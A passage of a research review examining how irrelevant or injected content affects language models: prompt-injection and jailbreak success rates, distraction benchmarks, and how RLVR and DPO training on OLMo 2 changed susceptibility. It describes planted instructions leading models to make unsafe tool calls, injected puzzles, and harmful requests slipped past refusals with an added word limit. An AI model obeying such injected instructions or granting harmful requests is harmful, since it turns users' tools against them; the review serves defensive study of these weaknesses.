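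A model that can call tools while it reasons can do harm even if nobody else can read its chain of thought and its final answer is safe. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call outside services while reasoning, then planted instructions to make unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 87% of them with 8,000. The tools were simulated, so the size of the effect in a real product is uncertain.

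### Irrelevant material and the length of reasoning

Thinking looks much less helpful against irrelevant content. Lee and colleagues' benchmark, NoisyBench, covers 11 datasets in four areas: answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question has a clean version and three noisy ones, which add a random document, a random chat history or a hard negative. The team removed distractors that might help with the answer, leaving 2,766 examples per version.

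Random chat histories lowered the average scores of the seven reasoning models tested by 16% to 29%. Random documents lowered the scores of six models by 8% to 25%, and hard negatives lowered them by 30% to 44%. The seventh model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's output, dropped 64% with random documents and 81% with hard negatives.

The "up to 80%" figure comes from that one model and depends on Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to low numbers. For example, the harmonic mean of 10 and 90 is 18, while the ordinary mean is 50. Llama's score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which lowered the harmonic mean of all 11 scores from 32.4 to 6.3. The ordinary mean fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%, which is still a large loss and close to what the other models lost with hard negatives.

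Lee and colleagues write that random distractors were enough to misalign the models. They cite drops on an alignment dataset that tests for social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. But their results table lists both of the lower scores under hard negatives, not random distractors. With random documents or chats, Gemini scored at least 84.0 and R1 at least 85.0. The evidence that unrelated distractors make a model more biased is therefore much weaker than the paper's text suggests.

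Lee and colleagues also report that models were less accurate when they used more computation at answer time. They grouped questions by how closely the distractor resembled the question in meaning. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the extra reasoning seems to come from the similarity. Lee and colleagues suggest that models mistake similar distractors for useful information and spend time examining them.

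This trend doesn't show that thinking longer caused the errors, because the researchers didn't control the amount of thinking. A confusing distractor could both lengthen the reasoning and lower accuracy. Cutting the reasoning short might have improved accuracy or lowered it further. The benchmark also includes only reasoning models, so it can't show that they are more easily distracted than others. Lee and colleagues then trained models to point out the useful parts of a noisy prompt, which worked better than rewarding correct answers alone.

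### Reasoning models beside ordinary ones

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) compares the two kinds of model. It gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Each problem came in two versions, one of which contained a red herring, a passage of about 37 words that looked relevant but wasn't needed. Every model answered each version five times with a request to explain its answer and five times without one, for a total of more than 45,000 graded answers. Two different language models agreed on 97.6% of a sample of the grades.

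The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points overall, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Akimitsu sorted the models into those that reason by default, those that can reason but didn't under the default settings, and those with no reasoning mode.

| Models | Number | Clean accuracy | With red herring | Drop in points | Drop as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
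| Reason by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but did not | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the drops in points are too close to tell apart statistically. He warns that this null result doesn't prove the groups are equally vulnerable. The choice of measure also matters, because models that reason by default got the most questions right with the red herring in place and lost a smaller share of their correct answers. Their advantage could come from better training or greater size, since these are different models and no single model was tested with thinking both on and off.

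Requesting an explanation comes closer to such a test, because it prompts the same model to write out more of its work. The request raised accuracy by about 6 points, but the red herring lowered it equally with and without the request. This is a mild test, since the models that reason by default were already thinking, and 58% of all responses included an explanation even when the prompt didn't ask for one.

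The written explanations suggest why more reasoning doesn't filter out the red herring. When it was added, the share of answers whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the final answer followed from the model's own reasoning almost as often as before (84.6% against 85.9%), so the models mostly built a consistent argument on a wrong starting point. They also rated the problems with red herrings as very slightly easier than the clean ones. That difference isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold, but it gives no sign that the models had noticed an obstacle.

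Reasoning did change how the models failed. With the red herring present, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer across the five attempts, while models that reason by default gave more varied answers. Asking a reasoning model the same question several times may therefore reveal a problem, even though each answer looks sound.

Attack results are just as mixed. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families on 35 kinds of attack prompt. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. The reasoning models did better by 4 points in the DeepSeek family and 5 points in the Llama family, but Qwen showed no real difference.

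The averages combine types of attack with very different results. General prompt injections succeeded against the reasoning models 58% of the time and against the other models 67% of the time. Attacks that added misleading text to the end of the prompt succeeded more often against the reasoning models, at 30% compared with 8% for the others. That category contained only one kind of prompt, with three samples per prompt and model, so its rates are rough. About half of the 35 prompts were role-play jailbreaks, which reveal little about distraction.

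The pairs of models aren't well matched either. Krishna and colleagues compared a 49-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter one, and a Qwen reasoning model with a Qwen model specialised in programming. The models in each pair differed in training as well as thinking, so the 3-point average difference can't be credited to thinking.

### Thinking on and off in Claude models

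Claude's extended thinking can be switched on or off, so its effect can be tested without changing the model's weights. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview and two older Claude models, gives success rates for a single injection attempt when the model operates a computer through its screen. "Standard thinking" probably means that extended thinking was off.

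| Model | Extended thinking | Standard thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |

Extended thinking lowered the attack success rate by about 2 percentage points for the two older models and made no useful difference for Mythos Preview, which attackers almost never beat in either mode. The gap between models is far larger. Mythos Preview's rate is about a fortieth of Opus 4.6's with extended thinking and about a fiftieth with standard thinking. Anthropic changed many things between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but how long the models think before answering can't be the main reason for the improvement.

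The setting also matters more than extended thinking. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives newer figures from Gray Swan's injection benchmark. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other companies' models, at 9.2%. Opus 5's figure is higher than the 2.0% Anthropic gave earlier, probably because Gray Swan's tests now include 670 more attacks. Every model had extended thinking on, so the results show how safe these models are while thinking but not how much the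 thinking contributes. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, a safety filter triggered a switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, but attacks succeeded about equally rarely with and without the switch.

### Why thinking helps in some tests and not others

The tests in which thinking helped most gave the model a clear rule in its prompt. In OpenAI's maths problems, the rule was to ignore the text between the tags, and in the open-model tests, the rule was not to follow instructions in the data. Zaremba and colleagues say that a model can stay safe under attack only if it can tell the parts of its prompt apart, there are rules about what is allowed, it knows those rules, and it applies them to the case at hand. They present evidence that extra reasoning helps the model apply the rules, but they do not address the other three conditions.

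A model isn't told that a red herring in an economics problem is irrelevant, so it has to work this out from the problem itself. Thinking longer gives it more time to check whether the passage matters, but also more time to build the passage into the solution. The same is true of a hard negative. A random chat history should be easier to dismiss, which is consistent with the smaller losses that most models suffered with one in NoisyBench.

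The studies also differ in what counts as failure. In OpenAI's maths tests, an attack succeeded only if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, so a model that ignored the instruction to say 42 but gave a different wrong answer would count as robust. Lee et al. and Akimitsu counted every wrong answer as a failure. Both sets of results could therefore be right if thinking longer helps a model resist planted instructions but doesn't help it answer correctly when the prompt is cluttered.

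Injected puzzles fall between these cases. Extra thinking should help the model recognise that the instruction to solve the puzzle is out of place, but it may also let the model get caught up in solving it. The result probably depends on whether the model questions the instruction before it starts on the puzzle. None of these studies varied the length of thinking while holding the model's weights fixed and injecting such puzzles, so the balance between the two effects is unknown.

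How much a model gains from thinking longer may depend on its training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked prompt resemble what the model saw in training. In its experiments, simple ways of adding reasoning greatly improved models that were already fairly robust and helped weaker ones less. Model size did not explain the pattern. If this holds for injected puzzles, a model as easily misled as DeepSeek-R1 would gain little from longer thinking until further training taught it to recognise an injected instruction.

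## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds to the problem

Zhang and colleagues base their remark about alignment techniques on a small experiment that compares OLMo 2 before and after RLVR. They gave two public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model the same questions with and without injected puzzles. They report the results in a single table, and their description of the results contradicts the numbers in it.

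### What separates the two checkpoints

The earlier checkpoint, OLMo-2-7B-DPO, had gone through SFT and preference tuning. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct is the same model after one further stage, RLVR. Because both had the same preference tuning, a difference between them is evidence about RLVR and can't show whether DPO makes a model easier to distract.

According to the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the prompts in the RLVR stage came from two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and from a set of instructions with constraints, so part of the reward was for doing exactly what a prompt asked. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also uses a second network to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. The developers started that network from a reward model they had trained on preference data, so preference judgements had a small indirect part in this stage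 too.

Neither checkpoint is a reasoning model. The Instruct version solves about a third of the problems in MATH, whereas the six reasoning models in the Amazon benchmark solved 87% to 98% of MATH-500 when no puzzle was present. A finding about how RLVR changes OLMo 2 may not carry over to a model that writes thousands of words before it answers.

### A table that contradicts its caption

Both checkpoints answered questions from MATH and MMLU-Redux, first without a puzzle and then with each of the five puzzle types from the main benchmark. The table below gives accuracy in per cent, using Zhang and colleagues' column labels. The last row averages the five rows with puzzles.

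| Injected puzzle | MATH, "without RLVR" | MATH, "with RLVR" | MMLU-Redux, "without RLVR" | MMLU-Redux, "with RLVR" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 30.3 | 49.60 | 49.33 |
| Logic | 9.6 | 13.8 | 0.90 | 6.29 |
| Arithmetic | 9.8 | 12.4 | 0.68 | 9.66 |
| Competition maths | 14.0 | 17.4 | 0.80 | 6.69 |
| Brackets | 18.8 | 19.5 | 4.69 | 16.96 |
| Coding | 29.0 | 31.4 | 2.92 | 5.14 |
| Average with a puzzle | 16.2 | 18.9 | 2.0 | 8.9 |

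The researchers write that RLVR improved accuracy without distractors but made it fall more sharply with them, and the table's caption repeats the claim. The printed scores show the opposite. The columns labelled "with RLVR" have the lower score without distractors on both benchmarks and the higher score in all ten cells with a distractor puzzle. Either the column labels are swapped or the conclusion is backwards.

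*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the developers' own report, gives the 7-billion-parameter model MATH scores of 25.3 after SFT, 30.3 after DPO and 32.5 after RLVR. The last two scores also appear as the clean figures in the Amazon table, but with the labels exchanged. RLVR raised the MATH score at all four sizes in the OLMo 2 family, by 2.2 to 6.6 points, so a checkpoint that got worse at MATH after RLVR would be a surprise.

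The paper's discussion suggests that the two columns are swapped in the rows with puzzles as well as in the clean row. If only the clean scores were swapped, RLVR would have made the model less vulnerable to the puzzles. But Zhang and colleagues single out arithmetic and competition maths as the puzzles that hurt the RLVR model on MMLU-Redux, and those have the two lowest scores in the column labelled "without RLVR", at 0.68 and 0.80. In the column labelled "with RLVR", arithmetic has the second-highest score of the five, and coding and logic have the lowest. The researchers were evidently looking at the "without" column when they described the RLVR model.

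The most likely explanation is that the labels are swapped throughout and the stated conclusion is the one the researchers meant. As of January 2026, they had not posted a correction, and the only version of the paper was the original from 17 October 2025. Both checkpoints are public, so readers can rerun the test to check this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues probably copied the clean MATH scores from the OLMo 2 developers. Both scores match the developers' figures to the decimal, which a fresh run would rarely achieve, since a score of about 30% on 500 questions has a standard error of roughly 2 points. The developers measured MATH with four worked examples in the prompt. If the runs with puzzles left these out, the drop from clean to distracted scores mixes the effect of the puzzle with the effect of a different prompt. With the labels corrected, the DPO checkpoint scored 31.4 on MATH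 with a coding puzzle added and 30.3 without one, which may reflect such a difference in prompts. Comparing the two checkpoints under distraction is safer than comparing either with its clean score.

### How much RLVR added

With the labels swapped back, the averages look like this.

| | MATH, before RLVR | MATH, after RLVR | MMLU-Redux, before RLVR | MMLU-Redux, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
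| Clean accuracy | 30.3 | 32.5 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| Average with a puzzle | 18.9 | 16.2 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| Drop in points | 11.4 | 16.3 | 40.4 | 47.6 |
| Drop as a share of clean accuracy | 38% | 50% | 82% | 96% |

Accuracy under distraction fell on both benchmarks. On MATH, the drop from clean to distracted accuracy grew by about 5 points. A little over 2 of those points came from a higher clean score, and the rest from lower scores with puzzles. On MMLU-Redux, the clean score changed by only about 8 questions in 3,000, so nearly all of the change in the drop came from lower scores under distraction.

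RLVR made the model somewhat more susceptible to injected tasks, but most of the weakness was there before. Injected tasks lowered the DPO checkpoint's score on MMLU-Redux by 40 points, compared with 48 for the Instruct checkpoint, and its drop on MATH was about 70% as large as the Instruct checkpoint's. The larger part of the weakness arose in pretraining, SFT or DPO, but the experiment doesn't include the checkpoints that would show which.

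Some of the MATH differences could also be chance. If two models score $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With arithmetic puzzles, the scores were 12.4% and 9.8%. If the MATH test used the same 500 questions as the main benchmark, the standard error is 2.0 points and the 2.6-point gap is 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in five. Only the gap with logic puzzles, 13.8% against 9.6%, reaches two standard errors. All five MATH gaps go the same way, which is some evidence of a real difference, but the five runs reuse the same questions, so they are not independent.

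MMLU-Redux has 3,000 questions, and the gaps on it are much larger. The smallest gap, with coding puzzles, is 2.2 points, or more than four standard errors, and the gap with arithmetic puzzles is about sixteen. These two checkpoints do differ on MMLU-Redux, whatever the cause.

It is less clear what the result measures. A score of 2% on multiple-choice questions suggests that the model was choosing the attacker's option E. The experiment tested the two OLMo 2 checkpoints only on puzzles with orders attached, not on plain injections. RLVR may therefore have made the model more likely to start on the puzzle, or just more likely to obey the order. Zhang and colleagues suppose the former when they say that RLVR makes models more persistent.

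### What a second training run might have shown

Those margins of error account only for chance in which questions a benchmark contains. The outcome of a training run also depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much these choices matter for safety. They used 25 recipes for pretraining data and pretrained three models on each, which differed only in their random seed. Each of the 75 models then went through the same SFT and DPO twice, with the training examples in a different order each time. For each of the resulting 150 one-billion-parameter models, the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse across about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

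The models differed considerably in that overall failure rate. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between them, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order in which they saw the same post-training examples for the remaining 19%. The last share is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11% to 37%.

Comparing OLMo 2 before and after RLVR avoids the two larger sources of variation, because both checkpoints come from one pretraining run, but it doesn't avoid the third, example order. A second RLVR run from the same DPO checkpoint could have ended up more or less distractible than the released one, which was the only one Zhang and colleagues had to test. Chang and colleagues' figures don't show how far apart two such runs would be, because they measure refusals in small models whose training stopped before any reinforcement learning. The gap that the bracket puzzles produced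 on MMLU-Redux, 17.0% against 4.7%, is probably too big for example order alone to explain.

The larger worry is whether the result would hold for a different model. Chang and colleagues also compared models prompt by prompt and found that two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for two runs of the same data recipe and 0.779 for models from different recipes. Repeating a run with its original seed on other hardware gave a model barely closer to the original than a new seed would have. The pattern held at three model sizes. If weaknesses to distraction behave in the same way, an effect of RLVR in one model could partly be a quirk of that model's pretraining.

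*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tracked unintended habits learned from SFT data across the later checkpoints of Tülu 3, whose recipe OLMo 2 follows. After DPO and RLVR, some habits were stronger and others weaker, but they rarely vanished. The paper found no simple way to predict whether a habit would strengthen or weaken.

### Finding the right item among competing ones

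Two other groups have compared models before and after this kind of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested the same two OLMo 2 checkpoints, plus the base model and the SFT checkpoint. Each prompt lists several names, each paired with a task, followed by a block of distracting text and a question about which task belongs to one of the names. The model is right if it ranks the correct task above all the other candidates.

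| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Failures in 400 trials |
|---|---|
| Base model | 194 |
| After SFT | 58 |
| After DPO | 49 |
| After RLVR | 48 |

After RLVR, OLMo 2 was exactly as good as before at picking one item out of several similar ones, though it seems to have coped worse with injected puzzles. The selection test contains no competing instruction, so it measures a different ability. Even so, if RLVR did make OLMo 2 more distractible, it probably did so by changing which instructions the model acts on, rather than by making it worse at keeping track of what the prompt contains.

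The result was less reassuring for a second model, one of the RL-Zero models released with Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues describe these models as trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO in between, which removes the influence of those two stages. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed the version trained on coding problems through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. With ten pairs in the prompt, its recall fell from 59% to 51%. They ran 300 trials at each point, so the 8-point fall is about two standard errors. A change in how the model phrases its answers can't explain the fall, because the scoring considers only the candidate tasks.

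They also tested whether the model still held the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the correct task from the model's internal activity. On the run where recall fell, the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. In another measurement, also during training on a coding reward, they refitted a probe at every checkpoint, and its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. The model may therefore have lost some of the information and kept some without using it in its answer.

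This evidence comes from a single training run. Ravulapalli and Chadha call their comparisons of checkpoints observational, and they have not released all of the underlying data. Reinforcement learning itself may not have caused the fall. Thousands of steps on nothing but coding problems might erode an unrelated skill under any training method, and testing this would require a control run trained to imitate correct programs. The RL-Zero set offers a partial check because it includes models trained on mathematics, on instruction following and on a general mix as well as on code. If the model trained on instruction following were the easiest to hijack, that would point to obedience as the cause. A large effect in the maths model would suggest something closer to the explanation that Zhang and colleagues prefer.

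### Vision-language models before and after reasoning training

The widest set of before-and-after comparisons comes from models that read images as well as text. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distract-Bench, a benchmark built from existing questions about charts, diagrams, photographs and mathematical figures. An image generator added one detail to each picture that was true and plausible but irrelevant to the question. People then checked every edited image and discarded those in which the detail changed the answer or looked wrong, leaving 506 of the original 800 questions.

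The researchers compared two ordinary models with versions of them that other groups had trained to reason. Five of these versions started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The last column gives the share of answers that mentioned the added detail.

| Model | Clean accuracy | With added detail | Drop in points | Mentions the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no reasoning training | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 | 19.0% |
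| MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 31.4% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 | 21.9% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 25.1% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 | 19.0% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, ordinary version | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, thinking version | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 | 38.9% |

The added detail reduced accuracy more after reasoning training in all six comparisons. In five of them, the reasoning-trained model was also less accurate than its parent on questions with the added detail, by 1.8 to 12.4 points. The sixth, MMR1, lost more accuracy than its parent but still answered more of these questions correctly, so it is the better choice of the two for cluttered images. R1-OneVision and Vision-R1 were less accurate than their parent even on clean images, which suggests that their training made them somewhat worse in general.

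As a control, Sun and colleagues degraded the same 506 images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, which make a picture harder to see without adding anything misleading. On questions that both models in a pair had solved with the clean image, the reasoning models' failure rate was 5.9 percentage points higher than their parents' when the detail was added, but 0.3 points lower when the image was corrupted. Reasoning training had made the models worse at ignoring a clear but irrelevant detail, while barely changing how well they handled poor images.

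The answers offer some evidence of how the added details caused errors. Every model mentioned the added detail more often in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The share of all answers that were wrong and mentioned the detail rose after reasoning training in every pair, from 8.9% to between 9.9% and 15.2% for the Qwen2.5-VL family and from 8.3% to 12.8% for Qwen3-VL. But how often a model mentioned the detail was only loosely related to how many points it lost. Vision-R1 mentioned it exactly as often as its parent and still lost nearly twice as many points, while MMR1 mentioned it most often in its family and lost the least of the reasoning versions. A model that writes more has more room to mention an irrelevant detail in passing or to dismiss it explicitly.

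It is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributes to this. Sun and colleagues say the reasoning models were trained by imitating written-out reasoning, learning from a stronger model's output, reinforcement learning, or some mixture of these. MM-Eureka's developers describe its training as rule-based reinforcement learning, which makes it the closest to RLVR in the group. Its accuracy with the added detail was only 1.8 points below its parent's, a gap well within chance for 506 questions. The five variants also share one parent, so a lucky score for Qwen2.5-VL on these images would make all of them look worse. Together, the comparisons are decent evidence that some kind of reasoning training makes models less able to ignore irrelevant details, but weak evidence that rewarding checkable answers is the cause.

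### Reinforcement learning on cluttered prompts

RLVR prompts usually contain only a problem and perhaps a constraint on the answer, so a model trained on such prompts is never rewarded for ignoring irrelevant content. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe that models trained with RLVR remain fragile when their context contains superfluous or tangential material. Their method trains a model both to write misleading hints for its own training problems and to solve the problems despite them. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters gained an average of 7 to 10 points on seven maths benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure resistance to an injected task, but the gains suggest that the fragility isn't an unavoidable result of rewarding correct answers.

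Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning on questions that had distractors mixed in, and rewarded only the final answer. Qwen3-4B's average score rose in all three noisy conditions, from 35.7 to 38.1 with random documents, from 34.8 to 39.2 with random chat histories and from 24.6 to 31.5 with hard negatives. The Llama model trained on R1's output improved from 11.6 to 19.5 with random documents but fell from 23.0 to 21.6 with chat histories.

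The scores on individual datasets make the gains look less like resistance to distraction. Qwen3-4B improved by 9 to 13 points on competition mathematics and by about 9 on graduate-level science questions, whatever the distractor. On the three datasets that require answering from retrieved documents, where telling useful text from useless text matters most, it got worse or stayed level in eight of nine cases. Much of the improvement may therefore be better mathematics and science, which reinforcement learning on correct answers tends to produce. Even so, the model's higher scores on prompts with distractors are the opposite of what the OLMo 2 comparison found. The two training runs differed in whether their prompts contained distracting text.

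## Whether preference tuning adds to the problem

Zhang and colleagues' puzzle tests on OLMo 2 start from the DPO checkpoint, so they do not show whether DPO added to the weakness. The most direct evidence about DPO concerns a different distractor, a harmless extra instruction, and a different failure, in which the model grants a request it should refuse.

### Harmful requests with a word limit attached

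Xiao and Aranguri tied distractor-triggered compliance to the DPO stage by comparing the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 just before and just after it. One prompt in their summary of the work asks for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. The extra instruction, here the word limit, can be unrelated to the request. "Use only exclamation marks" and "respond in formal English" have a similar effect.

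The researchers took 120 prompts of this form from a public collection of real users' messages and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-5-mini rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counted as harmful. A human annotator labelled 500 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6% of them. The SFT checkpoint gave almost no harmful answers with or without the extra instruction. The DPO checkpoint gave few without the instruction, but 7.63% of its answers were harmful with it.

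That rate is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. If every prompt had the average rate and attempts were independent, ten tries would produce at least one harmful answer about 55% of the time. Model size didn't help either. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also refused nearly all of the bare requests but complied with 25% of those that ended in a distractor.

The harm in the published examples is mild. One prompt asks for "something harmful" to say when the speaker wants to be paid for driving someone, and the DPO model answers with an angry rant about freeloading. The 7.63% rate therefore includes some answers that many people would not call dangerous, and the paper doesn't break it down by severity.

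### Where the preference pairs came from

OLMo 2's DPO stage used 378,341 automatically generated preference pairs. For each prompt, the developers sampled answers from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The developers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the pool also included answers from early SFT versions of OLMo 2 itself.

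The choice of GPT-4o as judge comes from the Tülu 3 recipe. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared several models as judges by having each label the same 10,000 prompts and answers, then training with each set of labels. GPT-4o's labels gave slightly better results on average, but those from GPT-4 Turbo and the largest Llama 3.1 did about as well, and GPT-4o was chosen partly because it was cheap and easy to use.

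A pipeline like this can reward harmful compliance without anyone intending it. Some of the 20 models will refuse a dubious request and others will answer it. If GPT-4o gives an answer the top score and the random draw picks a refusal as the rejected response, training on that pair pushes the model being tuned to comply.

In one such pair from the OLMo 2 data, the user asks for a medieval British insult aimed at someone called Tobi. The preferred answer calls him "dumber than a turnip", and the rejected one is a refusal.

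### Tracing the behaviour to particular pairs

Xiao and Aranguri found this behaviour without looking for it. They compared the changes in the model's answers to ordinary user prompts with what each preference pair rewarded, then grouped the prompts and pairs that matched. In one group, the DPO checkpoint used bold text about six times as often as before. In another, it gave longer replies to greetings. In a third, it granted harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint had refused, and the matching training pairs rewarded answering over refusing.

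They then ranked every pair by how much it probably contributed to the third change. The ranking uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads text.

1. Grok 4.1 wrote 8,000 harmful prompts. The researchers ran each one 100 times through both checkpoints, with and without a distractor, and kept 150 for which only the DPO checkpoint gave harmful answers, and only when the distractor was present.
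2. For each of the 150 prompts, they fed a harmful answer from the DPO checkpoint and a harmless one from the SFT checkpoint through the SFT model. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over each answer and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The mean of the 150 differences is a single vector, $v$, that points from refusing towards complying.
3. For each preference pair $d$, they computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, which gives a vector $v_d$.
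4. They scored each pair by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and sorted the pairs by score:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v \cdot v_d}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that training on the pair pushes the model toward the unwanted behaviour. A score near 0 means that the pair is unrelated to that behaviour, and a negative score means that training on the pair pushes the model away from it, as when the preferred answer is a refusal.

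To check $v$, the researchers added a scaled copy of it to the SFT model's activations while the model was answering. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on prompts with a distractor and hardly changed on prompts without one, so the vector seems to capture this particular behaviour and not a general willingness to do harm. Ranking all 378,341 pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with about $320 for a method based on training gradients and about $500 for having a language model read every pair.

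### Retraining on altered data

A high score shows only that a pair resembles the behaviour. To test whether the pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data, reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint and measured the harmful answers again.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers with a distractor |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
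| Swap the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four source models | 1.17% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by more than half, while removing the same number of random pairs barely changed it. Swapping the labels on the top-ranked pairs, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, cut the rate even more, and Xiao and Aranguri report a 78% reduction. Some of that reduction did not depend on which pairs they chose, because swapping 30,000 random labels also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. Compared with that control, swapping the top-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by two thirds.

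The random controls also show how much the rate varies between training runs. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, so a difference of about a point between two methods is little evidence of a real difference. The paper reports margins of error of about 0.4 points, which are too narrow, because sampling 12,000 answers would give a margin of about 0.5 points even without variation between training runs. The fall from 7.63% to 2.86% is much larger than this noise.

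A smaller intervention gives even stronger evidence that the data is responsible. A language model ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one, and removing the top 3,000 lowered the rate to 3.48%. Less than 1% of the pairs therefore accounted for about half of the effect.

The result for source models is harder to interpret. Removing two versions of InternLM 2.5, the larger Gemma 2 and GPT-4o (which had also done the grading) lowered the rate to 1.17%. These four models supplied about 92,600 of the preferred answers, so dropping every pair that involved them removed at least a quarter of the data, and the paper has no control that removes as much data at random. Dropping four different models, chosen by the language model's toxicity ranking, also lowered the rate, to 3.03%. Either the bad pairs came from many sources or a smaller dataset reduces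 the effect anyway.

Even so, the retraining tests show that mislabelled pairs, not DPO itself, caused most of the effect. Changing a small part of the data while keeping the same algorithm and settings gave a much safer model. The best repairs still left a rate of 1% to 2%, while the SFT checkpoint was close to zero. DPO may have caused some of this difference, but it could equally come from bad pairs that the ranking missed.

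Cleaning data this way may not work for every unwanted habit. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested several methods, including variants of Goodfire's activation-based approach, on broad behaviours that models pick up in SFT. Removing the data that the methods identified as responsible often worked less well than removing data at random. Distractor-triggered compliance may be easier to filter out because it is narrower and the preference pairs behind it share an obvious feature, a preferred answer that complies where the rejected one refuses.

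### What DPO gained and what the repairs cost

The DPO stage also improved OLMo 2. Xiao and Aranguri tested each version on GSM8K maths problems, IFEval, and XSTest, which here measures how often a model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| | After SFT | After DPO | DPO, top 30,000 removed | DPO, top 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 53.8% | 72.5% | 72.9% | 68.2% |
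| IFEval accuracy | 65.2% | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Needless refusals (XSTest) | 14.4% | 6.8% | 9.2% | 11.2% |

Retraining without the top-ranked pairs preserved the gains in maths and instruction following. Needless refusals rose slightly, but the increase is about as large as the margin of error. Every retrained model, including those with random removals, scored worse on this test than the original model's 6.8%, so the original was probably somewhat lucky.

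Swapping labels did more harm, lowering the maths score by about 4 points and undoing more than half of the reduction in needless refusals. Swapping random labels did almost the same damage (68.5% in maths and 10.8% needless refusals), so the harm comes from training on thousands of reversed preferences, regardless of which pairs are reversed. Dropping the four source models did not visibly lower the maths score, which was 74.2%.

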